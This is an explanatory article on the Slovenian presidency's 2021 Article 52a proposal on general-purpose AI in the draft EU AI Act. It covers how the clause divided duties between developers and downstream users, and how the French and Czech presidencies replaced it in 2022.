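# Article 52a: the Slovenian presidency's 2021 proposal on general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

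## Why did general-purpose AI not fit the AI Act as first proposed?

Article 52a was a clause on general-purpose AI in an early draft of the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Slovenia added it in November 2021 while chairing the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate and adopt laws. A general-purpose AI system can serve many purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. For example, a text generator can draft letters, summarise case files and answer customers. Under the clause, the Act would not apply to such a system merely because someone put it on the market, and whoever gave it a regulated purpose would have to meet the Act's requirements. The French and Czech governments replaced the clause when they chaired the Council in 2022, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

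Slovenia was trying to fill a gap in the original draft of the AI Act by the European Commission, the EU's executive and the only institution that can propose EU laws.

### A product-safety law for software

The Commission's draft, published on 21 April 2021, focused on how AI is used. Its stated aim, on the page presenting the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), was to address "risks of specific uses of AI". Officials had also assessed mandatory requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk, but preferred to regulate only high-risk systems this way. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, this would keep compliance costs to a minimum.

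The result had four tiers. In the first, the Commission banned a few practices: subliminal manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people in ways that cause such harm, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places. The second tier covered high-risk systems, which firms could sell if they met a long list of conditions. The third carried transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine or that a video is artificial. The fourth covered everything else and imposed no duties, but firms were encouraged to sign voluntary codes of conduct.

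Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the draft Act's wording to a 2008 decision that serves as a template for EU product-safety rules. Such rules cover toys, lifts and medical devices, among other products. The manufacturer checks the product against essential requirements in the law, marks it "CE", and may then sell it anywhere in the EU. The theory is that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best, and so is best placed to do the checking. For medicines, by contrast, a public agency does the assessment before they go on sale.

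In the AI Act, the provider takes the manufacturer's place. The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. The user, called the "deployer" in the adopted Act, is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, except for private, non-professional use. When a hospital buys diagnostic software, the user is the hospital, not its patients.

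There were two ways for a system to become high-risk. It could be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needed an independent safety check under EU law. Or it could be on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy. The provider of a high-risk system then had to do the following:

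- run a documented risk management system and keep it up to date for as long as the system was in use;
- govern its data, so that the sets used for training and testing were relevant, representative, free of errors and complete (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out a softening here: the data had to meet this standard only "sufficiently", and in view of the system's purpose);
- write technical documentation covering design choices, the origin and labelling of the data, test reports and the role of any pre-trained models;
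- build in logging, and tools that let people oversee the system effectively;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- complete a conformity assessment before sale, meaning a check against all these requirements, which the providers of most stand-alone systems would carry out themselves.

Users had lighter obligations, such as keeping the logs when they, rather than the provider, controlled them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that the vast majority of all obligations fell on the provider.

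### A system sold for any task

The proposed scheme depended on a system's intended purpose. The Commission defined this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in the instructions, the sales and promotional material and the technical documentation. The Commission wrote that classification as high-risk followed from this purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation". A provider therefore largely classified its own system by how it described it. For example, a firm that sold its software as a tool for ranking job applicants placed it under the employment heading of the high-risk list.

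The proposal did not mention general-purpose AI, and a lawyer could have read its definition of "intended purpose" in two ways. Suppose a firm sells a text generator for whatever the customer likes. On the first reading, the system has no intended purpose, because the provider has specified no context or conditions of use. The provider is then never supplying a high-risk system, whatever customers go on to do with it. On the second reading, a promise of "any task" in the sales material includes screening job applicants and scoring borrowers, so the provider has intended many high-risk uses at once. The phrase "specific context" in the definition favours the first reading, but nothing in the definitions ruled out the second.

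Neither reading worked well. If the general system counted as high-risk, its provider would have had to meet requirements that depended on an intended purpose. The data, for example, had to be good enough for that purpose. The Commission also defined "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which left the provider of an all-purpose system with no obvious thing to measure. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" did not help, because it covered use that departs from the intended purpose and so also assumed that there was one.

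If the general system did not count as high-risk, the duties fell on the firm that adapted it or built it into a product. A small software house might, for example, rent a text generator from a large developer and turn it into a tool for ranking job applicants. The software house would then be the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to document where the training data came from and how people labelled them, though it had never seen the data and could not make the developer share the details. The Commission had evidently expected some firms to build on others' work, since the technical documentation had to cover the role of pre-trained models. But the downstream firm still had to find out what to write about the upstream model. An employer might also paste applications straight into the general system, without using a software house. It would then be hard to say which provider, if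 any, had intended the system for hiring.

In the summer of 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that vendors could try to avoid the ban on manipulative systems by selling "general purpose AI systems" that users can reconfigure, because the ban applied to systems intended to distort behaviour and few vendors would admit to that intention. They considered reconfigurable AI, rented out as an online service, to be a significant trend already. They also thought the draft did not deal well with cases where one firm's system classifies people, for example by their emotions, and a separate firm downstream puts the classification to harmful use. They were writing about the banned practices, but the same weakness also affected the high-risk tier, because both tiers depended on the purpose the provider declared for the system.

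The Commission seems to have regarded the omission as a consequence of its method rather than an oversight. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites minutes of Council meetings that the group obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The minutes record that the Commission initially thought a definition of general-purpose AI unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". This evidence calls for some caution because the group campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, the quotation is a fragment, and Schyns gives no date for the minutes. The only Council minutes pictured in the report are from 17 May 2022, so the phrase may well describe the Commission's first position in retrospect.

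The April 2021 draft largely regulated AI by its use, so a general-purpose tool needed no category of its own before somebody put it to a sensitive use. This created a practical problem, because much of the knowledge needed to meet the law's duties lay with the tool's developer rather than with whoever used it that way. The problem may have seemed minor at the time. ChatGPT, which made general-purpose AI familiar to the public, came out only in November 2022. Schyns's examples of general-purpose AI, listed two years after the draft, included large language models and "no code" platforms such as Google AutoML and Amazon SageMaker, on which customers train a system by uploading data.

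### How the Council took up the draft

The proposal then went to the two bodies that amend and adopt EU laws, the directly elected European Parliament and the Council. Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency and chairing its meetings for six months. Portugal held it until the end of June 2021, Slovenia for the rest of that year, then France and the Czech Republic in 2022. Delegates from all the governments go through a proposal in a working party, in this case the one for telecommunications and the information society. The presidency collects their objections and writes compromise texts, which are non-binding redrafts for discussion. Once there is enough agreement, ministers adopt a general approach, the Council's common position for its talks with the Parliament. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then settle the final wording in a trilogue.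 Little of this happens in public, and Slovenia's papers on the AI Act are marked "LIMITE", which restricts their circulation.

Slovenia described its work in a progress report of 22 November 2021, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The working party had begun discussing the proposal in April, under the Portuguese presidency, and met eight more times between 6 July and 16 November. At these meetings, the Commission presented the entire text in detail and the delegations gave their first reactions. Five online workshops with the same agendas let experts in the capitals ask questions. A sixth workshop, on 30 September, covered policing and justice.

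On 15 October the telecommunications ministers met by video for half a day to discuss only the AI Act. They backed a single law for all sectors and thought the EU could lead the world in setting standards. They also wanted more work on the scope and definitions, on requirements that firms could technically meet, and on the burden for small companies. Slovenia's account of the meeting does not mention general-purpose AI.

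By then the presidency had asked the governments for written comments on the first 29 articles by 26 October, and eighteen had replied. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table dated 18 November, compiles the comments of 17 of them. Several governments address the problem indirectly in their opening remarks. Belgium observed that AI systems "can be repurposed for various uses", though it was arguing for more specialised treatment of sectors such as law enforcement. It also asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier is responsible for lowering a risk, and whether they could settle this by contract, at the risk of shifting all responsibility to the user.

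The Netherlands wanted clearer roles for organisations that are both provider and user, and urged the Council to put quality before speed. Slovakia had found the deadline too short to draft any amendments. It objected to the product-safety model itself because, it argued, technical standards written by private bodies do not always adequately protect health and fundamental rights. The Czech Republic, which would chair these negotiations a year later, still doubted that one law for all sectors was the right approach.

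Slovenia's progress report listed the roles of different actors among the unresolved issues. Several member states had noted that providers would carry most of the obligations. But firms develop and distribute AI systems through complex value chains, "where boundaries between different actors are not always clearly delineated", so the presidency suggested that it might be worth reconsidering who should do what. The report listed general-purpose AI separately, among the points that the new text already addressed. This division is slightly odd, because a general-purpose system built into someone else's product is a clear example of the value chain problem. Slovenia was proposing an answer for that case while leaving the broader question of roles to its successors.

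The text is dated 29 November 2021, one day before the working party was due to discuss it and less than five weeks after the deadline for comments. Like the progress report, it is titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2021). Slovenia called it a first, partial compromise. It covered Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III, which contain the scope, the definitions, the bans and the rules for deciding what is high-risk. The presidency narrowed the definition of AI, excluded national security and pure research, extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, and added insurance and digital infrastructure to the list of sensitive uses.

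The Slovenian presidency had not had time to work through Articles 8 to 22, which contained the Commission's requirements for high-risk systems and most of the obligations on providers. It changed Articles 13 and 18, along with a handful of later articles, only to match the new opening articles. It also added Article 52a, under which a general-purpose AI system would not count as having an intended purpose. The governments therefore had a proposal to keep general-purpose systems outside the high-risk rules before they had a full redraft of those rules.

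## What did Article 52a say, and was it a sound way to divide responsibility?

Article 52a left the Act's duties to whoever gave a general-purpose system a regulated use. This made sense for duties that depend on that use, such as making sure that a person can overrule the system. It made much less sense for duties that depend on how the developer trained the system, because the firm that had to meet them often couldn't find out how the training was done.

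### The clause and the reason for it

The clause is in the Council of the European Union's compromise text of 29 November 2021 (document 14278/21). It has a title to itself, between the transparency duties and the measures to support innovation. Its four paragraphs come to this:

1. Nobody brings a general-purpose AI system under the Act merely by placing it on the market, putting it into service or using it.
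2. Anyone who markets such a system under their own name, puts it into service or uses it "for an intended purpose that makes it subject to the provisions of this Regulation" counts as the provider of a regulated system.
3. So does anyone who integrates such a system, modified or not, into an AI system with a purpose of that kind.
4. All of this holds for open-source systems, whose code anyone may reuse, as well as for others.

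Slovenia also added a few words to the definition of "intended purpose", so that a general-purpose system would never count as having one. This change mattered as much as the article itself, because the high-risk rules depended on a system's intended purpose.

The presidency explained the clause in a new recital, 70a. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but create no duties themselves. Most of recital 70a repeats the point of the four paragraphs, that marketing or using a general-purpose system should not "as such" trigger any requirement. The presidency added at the end that developers of these systems "should cooperate, as appropriate" with downstream firms and the authorities. The Commission's draft already had a recital with the same expectation for companies that supply software tools, pre-trained models and data.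 Slovenia extended this expectation to general-purpose systems but did not put it in the articles, so a downstream firm could not have cited a duty to cooperate if its supplier ignored its questions.

The presidency had given its reason a week earlier, in the progress report (document 13802/1/21 REV 1). The Council of the European Union noted there that when one firm builds another's general technology into its own system, the developer of that technology may have little or no influence over whether the resulting system complies. This is true, but the downstream firm may have just as little influence over the training data, and the presidency didn't mention this when explaining the clause.

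### Any regulated purpose, not only a high-risk one

People often summarised the clause as keeping general-purpose AI outside the Act until somebody put it to a high-risk use. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a short note by the digital-policy group Open Future, describes it roughly this way. So does the law professor Lilian Edwards in *Expert opinion* (2022), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. She took the clause to cover anyone who uses a general-purpose system "for an intended high-risk purpose".

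The actual trigger was wider and covered any purpose that made the system subject to the Act. If a shop built a customer-service chatbot on a general language system, the chatbot would not be on the high-risk list, but Article 52 required providers to design systems intended to interact with people so that those people knew they were dealing with an AI. The shop would have become the provider and taken on that duty. A firm that turned a general system into a tool for social scoring would likewise have become the provider of a banned system. The shorthand is close enough for most purposes, since the heavy duties applied only to high-risk systems, but it makes the clause look more lenient than it was.

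### Gaps in the drafting

Slovenia used the term "general purpose AI system" in Article 3, the list of definitions, but did not define it there. The only description is in the recital, which refers to systems with "generally applicable functions". Its examples range from translating text and answering questions to recognising speech or images, generating sound or video, and "pattern detection". This is very broad. It covers a program that only turns speech into text, and "pattern detection" could describe most of machine learning. Vendors would have had a good reason to call ordinary products general-purpose. One of Edwards's examples is a facial recognition system that its developer could sell to control entry to prisons or to track customers for advertising. Under the Slovenian text, a vendor who did not specify where the system would be used could have argued that it was general-purpose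 image recognition and so had no intended purpose.

It is also unclear how far the bans and the transparency duties still applied to the developer itself. Article 52 ends with a sentence that preserves the high-risk requirements, but Article 52a has no such sentence for the bans or for the transparency duties in Article 52. A developer that opened its language system to the public as a chatbot could have argued that a system without an intended purpose cannot be "intended to interact" with anyone. An authority would presumably have replied that a chat window is meant for people, and that the words "by themselves only" in the first paragraph of Article 52a exempt only the act of marketing itself. The presidency's cover note would not have helped the authority, because it omits that qualification and states that marketing or using a general-purpose system should trigger none of the Act's requirements.

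In the same document, Slovenia widened the ban on manipulative systems to cover those that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour, even if nobody designed them to do so. That made the provider's declared purpose less important, but Article 52a arguably made it important again for general-purpose systems, whose developers could most easily say that they had no particular purpose.

Some of the wording is also inconsistent. The document defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use "for its intended purpose". A general-purpose system had no intended purpose, so literally nobody could have put one into service, though the clause refers to doing so three times. "Intended purpose" means the use that the provider intends, yet under the second paragraph a user became a provider by having an intended purpose. A court could have worked out what Slovenia meant, but these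 inconsistencies look like a result of the presidency writing the text in a few weeks.

### A hiring example

Suppose firm A sells online access to a general language system. Firm B builds this system into a tool that ranks CVs and sells the tool to employers. Employer C pastes job applications directly into A's system and asks for a ranking, instead of buying B's tool. Screening job applications is on the high-risk list.

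B is the provider of the CV tool because it has integrated a general-purpose system into a system with a regulated purpose. Employers who buy the tool are users, who have lighter duties. C is also a provider, because using A's system for a regulated purpose is enough to make it one. C has never written or sold any software, yet it would have all of a provider's duties, including registering the system in an EU database. A is not the provider of a high-risk system in either case.

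The clause set no minimum level of use, so an employer that ranked twenty applications on one afternoon would have had the same obligations as one that ranked thousands every month. The presidency may not have fully considered this, since the progress report describes the new provider as someone who markets a system or puts it into service for a specified purpose, and does not mention someone who simply uses it. The clause would also have given C a strong reason to buy B's tool instead, since C would then have been only a user.

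B and C could have met some of the duties by themselves. B could test its tool on old applications to see how well it ranks them and whether it marks down women or older people. B could also log each ranking and let the recruiter overrule it. A could do little of this for them, because it does not know how a given employer hires.

Other duties concerned A's work. The law required the provider to examine the training data for bias and gaps, and the data had to have suitable statistical properties for the people the system would be used on, in this case job applicants. The documentation had to cover the computing resources used for training and how the developer had obtained, selected and cleaned the data. Where appropriate, the provider also had to guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. B and C would have had no way to check any of this from outside.

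The annex on documentation might have given them some relief. It required details of training data only "where relevant", and let a provider describe how it had used pre-trained systems from other firms. A lenient authority might have accepted a page stating that the language system came from A. But the rule on data quality contained no exception for data collected by others. If A would not answer, B would have had to sign a declaration about things it could not verify or give up the product.

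The problem would also have recurred with every update. Under the draft, a provider had to repeat the conformity assessment whenever a change might affect compliance. If A altered its system, B and C might not notice that they had to repeat their assessments.

### How much the clause changed

Slovenia presented Article 52a as a clarification, and for B it was one. B had developed an AI system and sold it under its own name, so it was already the provider under the Commission's draft. The clause only removed any doubt about firms that incorporate a general system without modifying it.

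The Slovenian text slightly improved A's position. Under the Commission's draft, an authority could look at A's advertising and conclude that A had intended the system for hiring. Slovenia replaced this question of fact with a rule that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose. If A had advertised its system as good at everything, "including recruitment", the rule would have given it a defence that it did not have before. *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*, a mid-2022 New Statesman article by Williams, therefore slightly understates the change when it says that the Slovenian text "would have confirmed" that developers would remain largely untouched.

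Article 52a made the most difference to C. Under the Commission's draft, a user took on a provider's duties by putting their own name on a high-risk system, changing its purpose or substantially modifying it. None of these conditions applied to C, because A's system was not high-risk to begin with. C could have argued that it had developed nothing and was only using an unregulated system. Slovenia closed this gap for ordinary systems by adding a rule to Article 28 that covers anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. That rule could not apply to a system with no intended purpose, so Article 52a was needed to close the gap for such systems. It therefore made the Act stricter for employers like C, although it is remembered as an exemption.

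### The case for the clause

Business groups had argued for something like Article 52a for months. ZPP's *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), which the Polish employers' association published in October, complained that the draft did not distinguish clearly between developers, providers and users. According to the letter, this was hardest on companies that offer open-source models or general-purpose APIs, which let other firms' software use a system. Its example was a public deepfake detection tool that the police start to use. The tool's developer may not know this and may have no way to meet the duties that follow.

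The example is a good one, because detecting deepfakes for law enforcement was on the high-risk list and detecting them for a newspaper was not. If a developer had to comply because the police might use its system, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements for every customer. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) argued more generally in August that duties should follow the purpose for which a system is actually used, so that they arise only where there could be new risks. In July, CIPL (2021), a think tank on data policy, had praised the Commission for regulating high-risk uses rather than the technology itself. Even Edwards, who opposed the result, thought it impossible to evaluate the risk of a general-purpose system in the abstract.

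The Slovenian text also had the merit of making developers' own legal position clear. The Commission's draft had left open whether a general-purpose system had an intended purpose.

Google had pressed for a similar division of responsibility. In March 2021, a month before the Commission published its draft, Google's lobbyists told Commission officials that users should "bear the obligation not to discriminate" and make sure their use of a system complies with the law. The German news site netzpolitik.org obtained the minutes and reported on them in *Google tells EU that users bear responsibility for discrimination*. Google then called for a new legal category, the "deployer", to separate firms that put general-purpose AI into practice from those that provide it. According to Williams, Google said it would gladly supply information to show that deployers were complying, but wanted its obligations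 to end there.

Williams thought Slovenia "appeared to heed the industry's advice". The timing fits, though he cites no document that connects the two, and some governments had themselves asked for clearer roles. The Slovenian text also differs from Google's idea. It treated deployers as full providers instead of creating a separate category for them, and it did not oblige developers to hand over information, which Google had said it was willing to provide.

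### The case against it

Edwards welcomed the part of the clause that made deployers responsible without proof that they had made a "substantial modification". She had criticised the draft for letting them escape responsibility so easily. But she objected that Slovenia had released the developer from responsibility at the same time. The deployer "almost certainly" had no right to see the training or test data and no power to make the developer fix anything. Large suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had the data, the models and the money, had no obligations under the Act.

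Edwards considered it highly unlikely that buyers would have a contractual right to the papers they need, especially in long supply chains. She imagined an academic who publishes a training method, a start-up that uses it to train a model, a cloud company that sells a service based on the model, and a government department that buys the service for a public-facing system. The use becomes high-risk only when the department deploys the service, and the department may have no contract with anyone except the cloud company. A developer who wants to sell to recruiters does have a commercial reason to give them the papers. In the hiring example, B might persuade A to provide them if it were a large customer, but C would probably get the standard terms.

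She proposed joint responsibility instead, modelled on EU data protection law, where courts have begun to divide duties among several organisations according to what each controls. As a first step, she wanted any deployer who uses a general-purpose system in a high-risk area to have a legal right of access to training or test data. This directly addresses the weakness in the clause, but raw data might not help C much, since an employer could do little with a vast collection of text and would learn more from the developer's own test results.

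The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, went further in its May 2022 briefing, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*. It pointed out that hundreds of products may rest on one general system, so a single flaw can spread to all of them. For example, researchers had found anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's large language model GPT-3. The briefing also relayed an argument from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, that the exclusion could hurt European innovation. Small firms might find compliance too expensive or technically impossible, and so lose access to the best systems. Even if the developer helped, they would bear full responsibility for any damage and have no proper means of redress.

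The Future of Life Institute therefore wanted developers to meet the Act's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". Developers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and have an independent body check their systems before sale. Downstream firms could become providers alongside the developer.

This would have helped B, which could have relied on A's assessment for the parts it could not see. But the Act measured accuracy "in the light of" an intended purpose, so A would still have had to guess one, which was the problem Slovenia had tried to avoid. The plan would also have been oddly strict in places. A general translation service would have needed an outside assessor, while the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including CV-ranking tools, could check their own work.

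Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, made a related objection when France proposed duties for developers in 2022. She told Williams that most deployers would never use general-purpose AI for anything high-risk, and she doubted that they should all have to go through the requirements. She mentioned estimates of €100,000 to €300,000 for assessing a single piece of AI software. If those figures are right, they are also a reason to object to Article 52a, because it would have imposed that cost on every firm in B's position and every employer in C's.

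People concerned with the long-term risks of AI were divided over the clause. Some preferred it to the alternative then on offer. They accepted that developers of general systems would be largely unregulated, but thought rules written for CV scanners and credit scores would be wrong for these systems. They also thought that having no rules for the moment left room for better ones later. Others worried that companies would avoid assessment for the systems that needed it most.

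One suggestion was to make developers watch for high-risk uses of their systems, check them against the EU's register, and report any customer missing from it. That could work for a firm like A, whose customers use its system online, but not for someone who publishes an open-source model and never sees how people use it, and Article 52a treated the two alike. Some critics still saw an advantage in the article's separate title, because legislators could later add duties there for general-purpose systems without burdening other low-risk AI.

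## How did the French and Czech presidencies replace Article 52a in 2022?

France deleted Article 52a in May 2022 and gave the developers of general-purpose systems duties of their own. The Czech Republic, which took over the presidency in July, kept this structure but left the Commission to decide later how the duties would apply. The Council adopted the Czech version as its negotiating position in December.

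### The French text of May 2022

The governments went through the Slovenian text in detail on 11 January 2022, under the French presidency. Over the next four months, the presidency redrafted most of the rest of the Act. It returned to general-purpose AI on 13 May in a seven-page paper, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022, document 9029/22). The presidency said Article 52a needed to be replaced to strike a better balance between the developers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems who may rely on them.

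The paper finally defined a general-purpose AI system, as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", and gave much the same examples as the Slovenian recital. The term therefore remained as broad as before, but vendors had much less reason to want the label because it now brought duties instead of an exemption.

The new rules, Articles 4a to 4c, had a title to themselves. Article 4a kept the Act's bans and transparency duties in force for general-purpose systems, which closed a gap in the Slovenian draft. Article 4b covered every general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Its provider had to:

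- run a risk management system (Article 9);
- meet the rules on training and test data (Article 10);
- write technical documentation (Article 11) and keep it for ten years;
- supply instructions for use (most of Article 13);
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15);
- check its own compliance, sign a declaration of conformity and monitor the system after sale;
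- give downstream providers the information they needed to comply.

France left out logging (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14) and the formal quality management system required of other providers (Article 17). The paper doesn't explain these choices. Leaving out human oversight makes some sense, because oversight depends largely on the downstream product.

The remaining duties still referred to a system's intended purpose, which France said should be read as its possible use as a high-risk system. This made the rules workable in principle, but a text generator could be used to rank job applicants, score borrowers, mark exams and assess asylum claims. Its developer would have had to consider the risks of all these uses and whether its data suited each one. An authority might have accepted a more general assessment, since the text required providers to take account of the "generally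 acknowledged state of the art".

Micro, small and medium-sized firms were exempt from Article 4b. Article 4c exempted other providers if they explicitly and in good faith excluded high-risk uses in the instructions or other information supplied with the system. The exclusion did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". If the provider later learned of statistically significant trends of misuse, it had to take all necessary measures to stop them.

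The scope of this second exemption is unclear. The developer of a popular text generator always has some reason to think that customers will misuse it, so on a strict reading the companies with the most customers could never have used Article 4c. On a lenient reading, one line in the terms of service would have been enough until evidence of misuse appeared. Both exemptions also removed the duty to inform downstream firms, because that duty was in Article 4b.

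In the hiring example, firm B would still have been the provider of the CV-ranking tool, but firm A would have had to assess its language system for use in recruitment and give B the information it needed. If A had validly excluded high-risk uses, it would have had no obligations to B, and B would have been using the system against A's instructions.

### Better than Article 52a, but not good enough for its critics

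Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, told Williams that the French text was "a welcome improvement" on the full exemption. He still found it insufficient, because developers had to meet only some of the requirements, could assess themselves, and were fully exempt if they were small. He wanted general-purpose systems to meet every requirement in the Act.

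His complaint about self-assessment is the weakest of the three, since the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems could assess themselves too. The exemption for small firms is harder to defend. A firm with few employees can supply a system to hundreds of others, and under the exemption those customers would have been responsible for compliance, much as Article 52a had proposed.

Edwards, who had criticised the Slovenian text for burdening firms that could not inspect the systems they used, called the French one "a big improvement". Its duty to share information addressed that problem. But the text also let developers protect trade secrets and confidential business information, which she told Williams "could pretty much render this duty non-existent". Her worry seems justified. The text required firms to preserve secrets "as appropriate" without naming anyone to decide what was appropriate,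 and a developer could easily have called the make-up of its training data a secret.

She also objected to the omission of human oversight. She admitted that this duty would be extremely tough for developers of general-purpose systems, but thought deployers could not do much about it on their own either. This seems only partly right. A recruiter can ignore a ranking without the developer's help, but knowing when to ignore it is harder and requires the developer to describe the system's weaknesses.

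The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also wanted to divide the duties between original developers and those who adapt their systems for high-risk uses, giving each duty to whoever could best meet it. It opposed any lesser standard for general-purpose AI and warned that some of the proposals could discourage people from releasing open-source systems, which are easier for outsiders to examine. The French text made no allowance for open-source systems and expressly included them in its definition of general-purpose AI.

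The governments were divided when they discussed the French text on 17 May. According to the minutes that Schyns obtained, some welcomed the inclusion of general-purpose AI, while others said it should "not be covered by the regulation". The Commission, which had initially seen no need for a definition, now supported one.

### Objections from industry and Washington

The industry mainly argued that developers cannot control what customers do with a general-purpose system. Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE, who had also complained about the cost, told Williams that the French plan could widen the Act "quite dramatically". Her association wanted firms to be able to divide responsibilities by contract, which would give little protection to small customers on standard terms.

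Google told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to the providers of general-purpose AI. This was an exaggeration, because downstream providers of high-risk systems kept their own obligations. In a paper dated 11 July 2022, also among the documents Schyns obtained, Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". It said that the rules on data governance, transparency and what Schyns calls "human governance" would be difficult or impossible to meet. If "human governance" means human oversight, the French text of May did not require it.

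In an open letter to the Czech presidency that autumn, Microsoft saw no need for a separate section on general-purpose AI. It argued that without knowing a tool's purpose there was no way to comply with "any of the requirements for high risk". This is too strong, because a developer can record where its training data came from and defend its system against attackers without knowing who will use it. Microsoft's argument was more convincing for risk management and accuracy, which do depend on the use.

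On 27 September ten associations, led by the software trade body BSA (2022), urged the EU institutions to reject the recent proposals on general-purpose AI. They said that including general-purpose AI in the Act would overturn its risk-based approach, impose "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and slow the uptake of AI in Europe. Schyns reports that large technology companies had asked small firms to sign the appeal. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because it saw no benefit for them in a rule that would leave the compliance work with downstream firms. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta, signed, though it said that it forms its positions with its start-up members.

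The American government made similar points in its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an unofficial document setting out its views. It argued that the draft placed duties on developers without considering how much control each had over high-risk uses. Developers might not know the context in which customers use their systems, so requiring all of them to manage the risks would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

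The US government also wanted the Council to delete Articles 4b(5) and 4c if they forced developers to disclose trade secrets. This was odd, because Article 4c didn't require any disclosure. It exempted developers who excluded high-risk uses, and American companies would have been among the main beneficiaries.

### The Czech postponement

The four main topics that the Czech presidency put to the governments on 5 July did not include general-purpose AI. The presidency asked the governments for written comments on the whole text by 2 September, and on 23 September it published a new version of Articles 4a to 4c (document 12549/22). This version replaced the "direct application of selected requirements" with an implementing act.

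An implementing act is a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. Under the procedure chosen, a committee of national representatives votes on the Commission's draft, and the Parliament has no vote. In its note on the final text, the presidency presented this as an advantage for the governments, which would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied.

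That final text is document 14954/22, dated 25 November 2022. The governments' ambassadors had agreed on it unanimously a week earlier, and ministers adopted it as the Council's general approach on 6 December. Its Article 4b required the Commission to adopt the implementing act within 18 months of the AI Act entering into force, and to adapt the requirements to the characteristics of general-purpose systems, technical feasibility, the value chain, and developments in the market and the technology. According to the note, there would also be a consultation and a detailed impact assessment, but Article 4b mentions neither.

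The postponement would not necessarily have let developers of general-purpose systems start complying later than anyone else. The Council wanted most of the Act to apply only 36 months after entry into force, so the Commission would have had to finish its rules well before ordinary high-risk providers needed to comply. The main risk was that the Commission might miss its deadline, because the adapted requirements would apply only once it had adopted an implementing act.

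The general approach also extended the list of requirements, from the articles France had selected to the entire chapter on high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight. The wording was close to what Benifei had asked for, but the Commission would adapt the requirements and decide how much of them to keep.

The duty to inform downstream providers did not depend on the implementing act, though the Commission could adopt further rules on what developers had to share. A developer that broke Article 4b or 4c risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The Czech presidency forgot to include these fines in September and added them in October.

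It also narrowed the exemptions slightly. Small firms with partner or linked enterprises lost their exemption, so that large companies could not use them as a front. Providers who excluded high-risk uses had to act on any misuse they learned of, in proportion to its scale and seriousness, and could no longer wait for a statistically significant trend.

The Council kept the downstream half of Article 52a in a new Article 23a. Anyone who marketed a general-purpose system as a high-risk system, put it into service as one or made it a component of one became the provider of a new high-risk system. Slovenia's text had also covered anyone who "uses" a system for a regulated purpose, but the Council dropped that word. An employer might still have been covered, because "putting into service" included supply for one's own use.

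### Did criticism and lobbying cause these changes?

Williams wrote that a backlash against the Slovenian text "prompted a major U-turn" by France. That is plausible, because France argued that its text shared responsibilities more fairly, which critics of Article 52a had asked for. But he cites no official or document to show that the backlash caused the change. The French paper does not mention any criticism, and the minutes of 17 May show only that some governments liked the result. Those governments may have raised the same objections as the critics in January.

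Corporate Europe Observatory makes a stronger claim about the Czech text, writing on the page presenting its report that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results". In the report itself, Schyns is more cautious and admits that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish how the lobbying worked. Council diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, and neither the French nor the Czech representation answered the group's request for comment.

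The documents show that large technology companies, their associations and the American government wanted developers to have fewer duties, and that the Czech presidency postponed those duties. They do not show that the presidency did so because of these groups, and some of the dates are evidence against that. The BSA statement came four days after the presidency published its solution, and *Tech Lobby Urges EU to Avoid Regs on "General AI"* (Bordelon, 2022) reported the statement as an attack on the Czech proposal.

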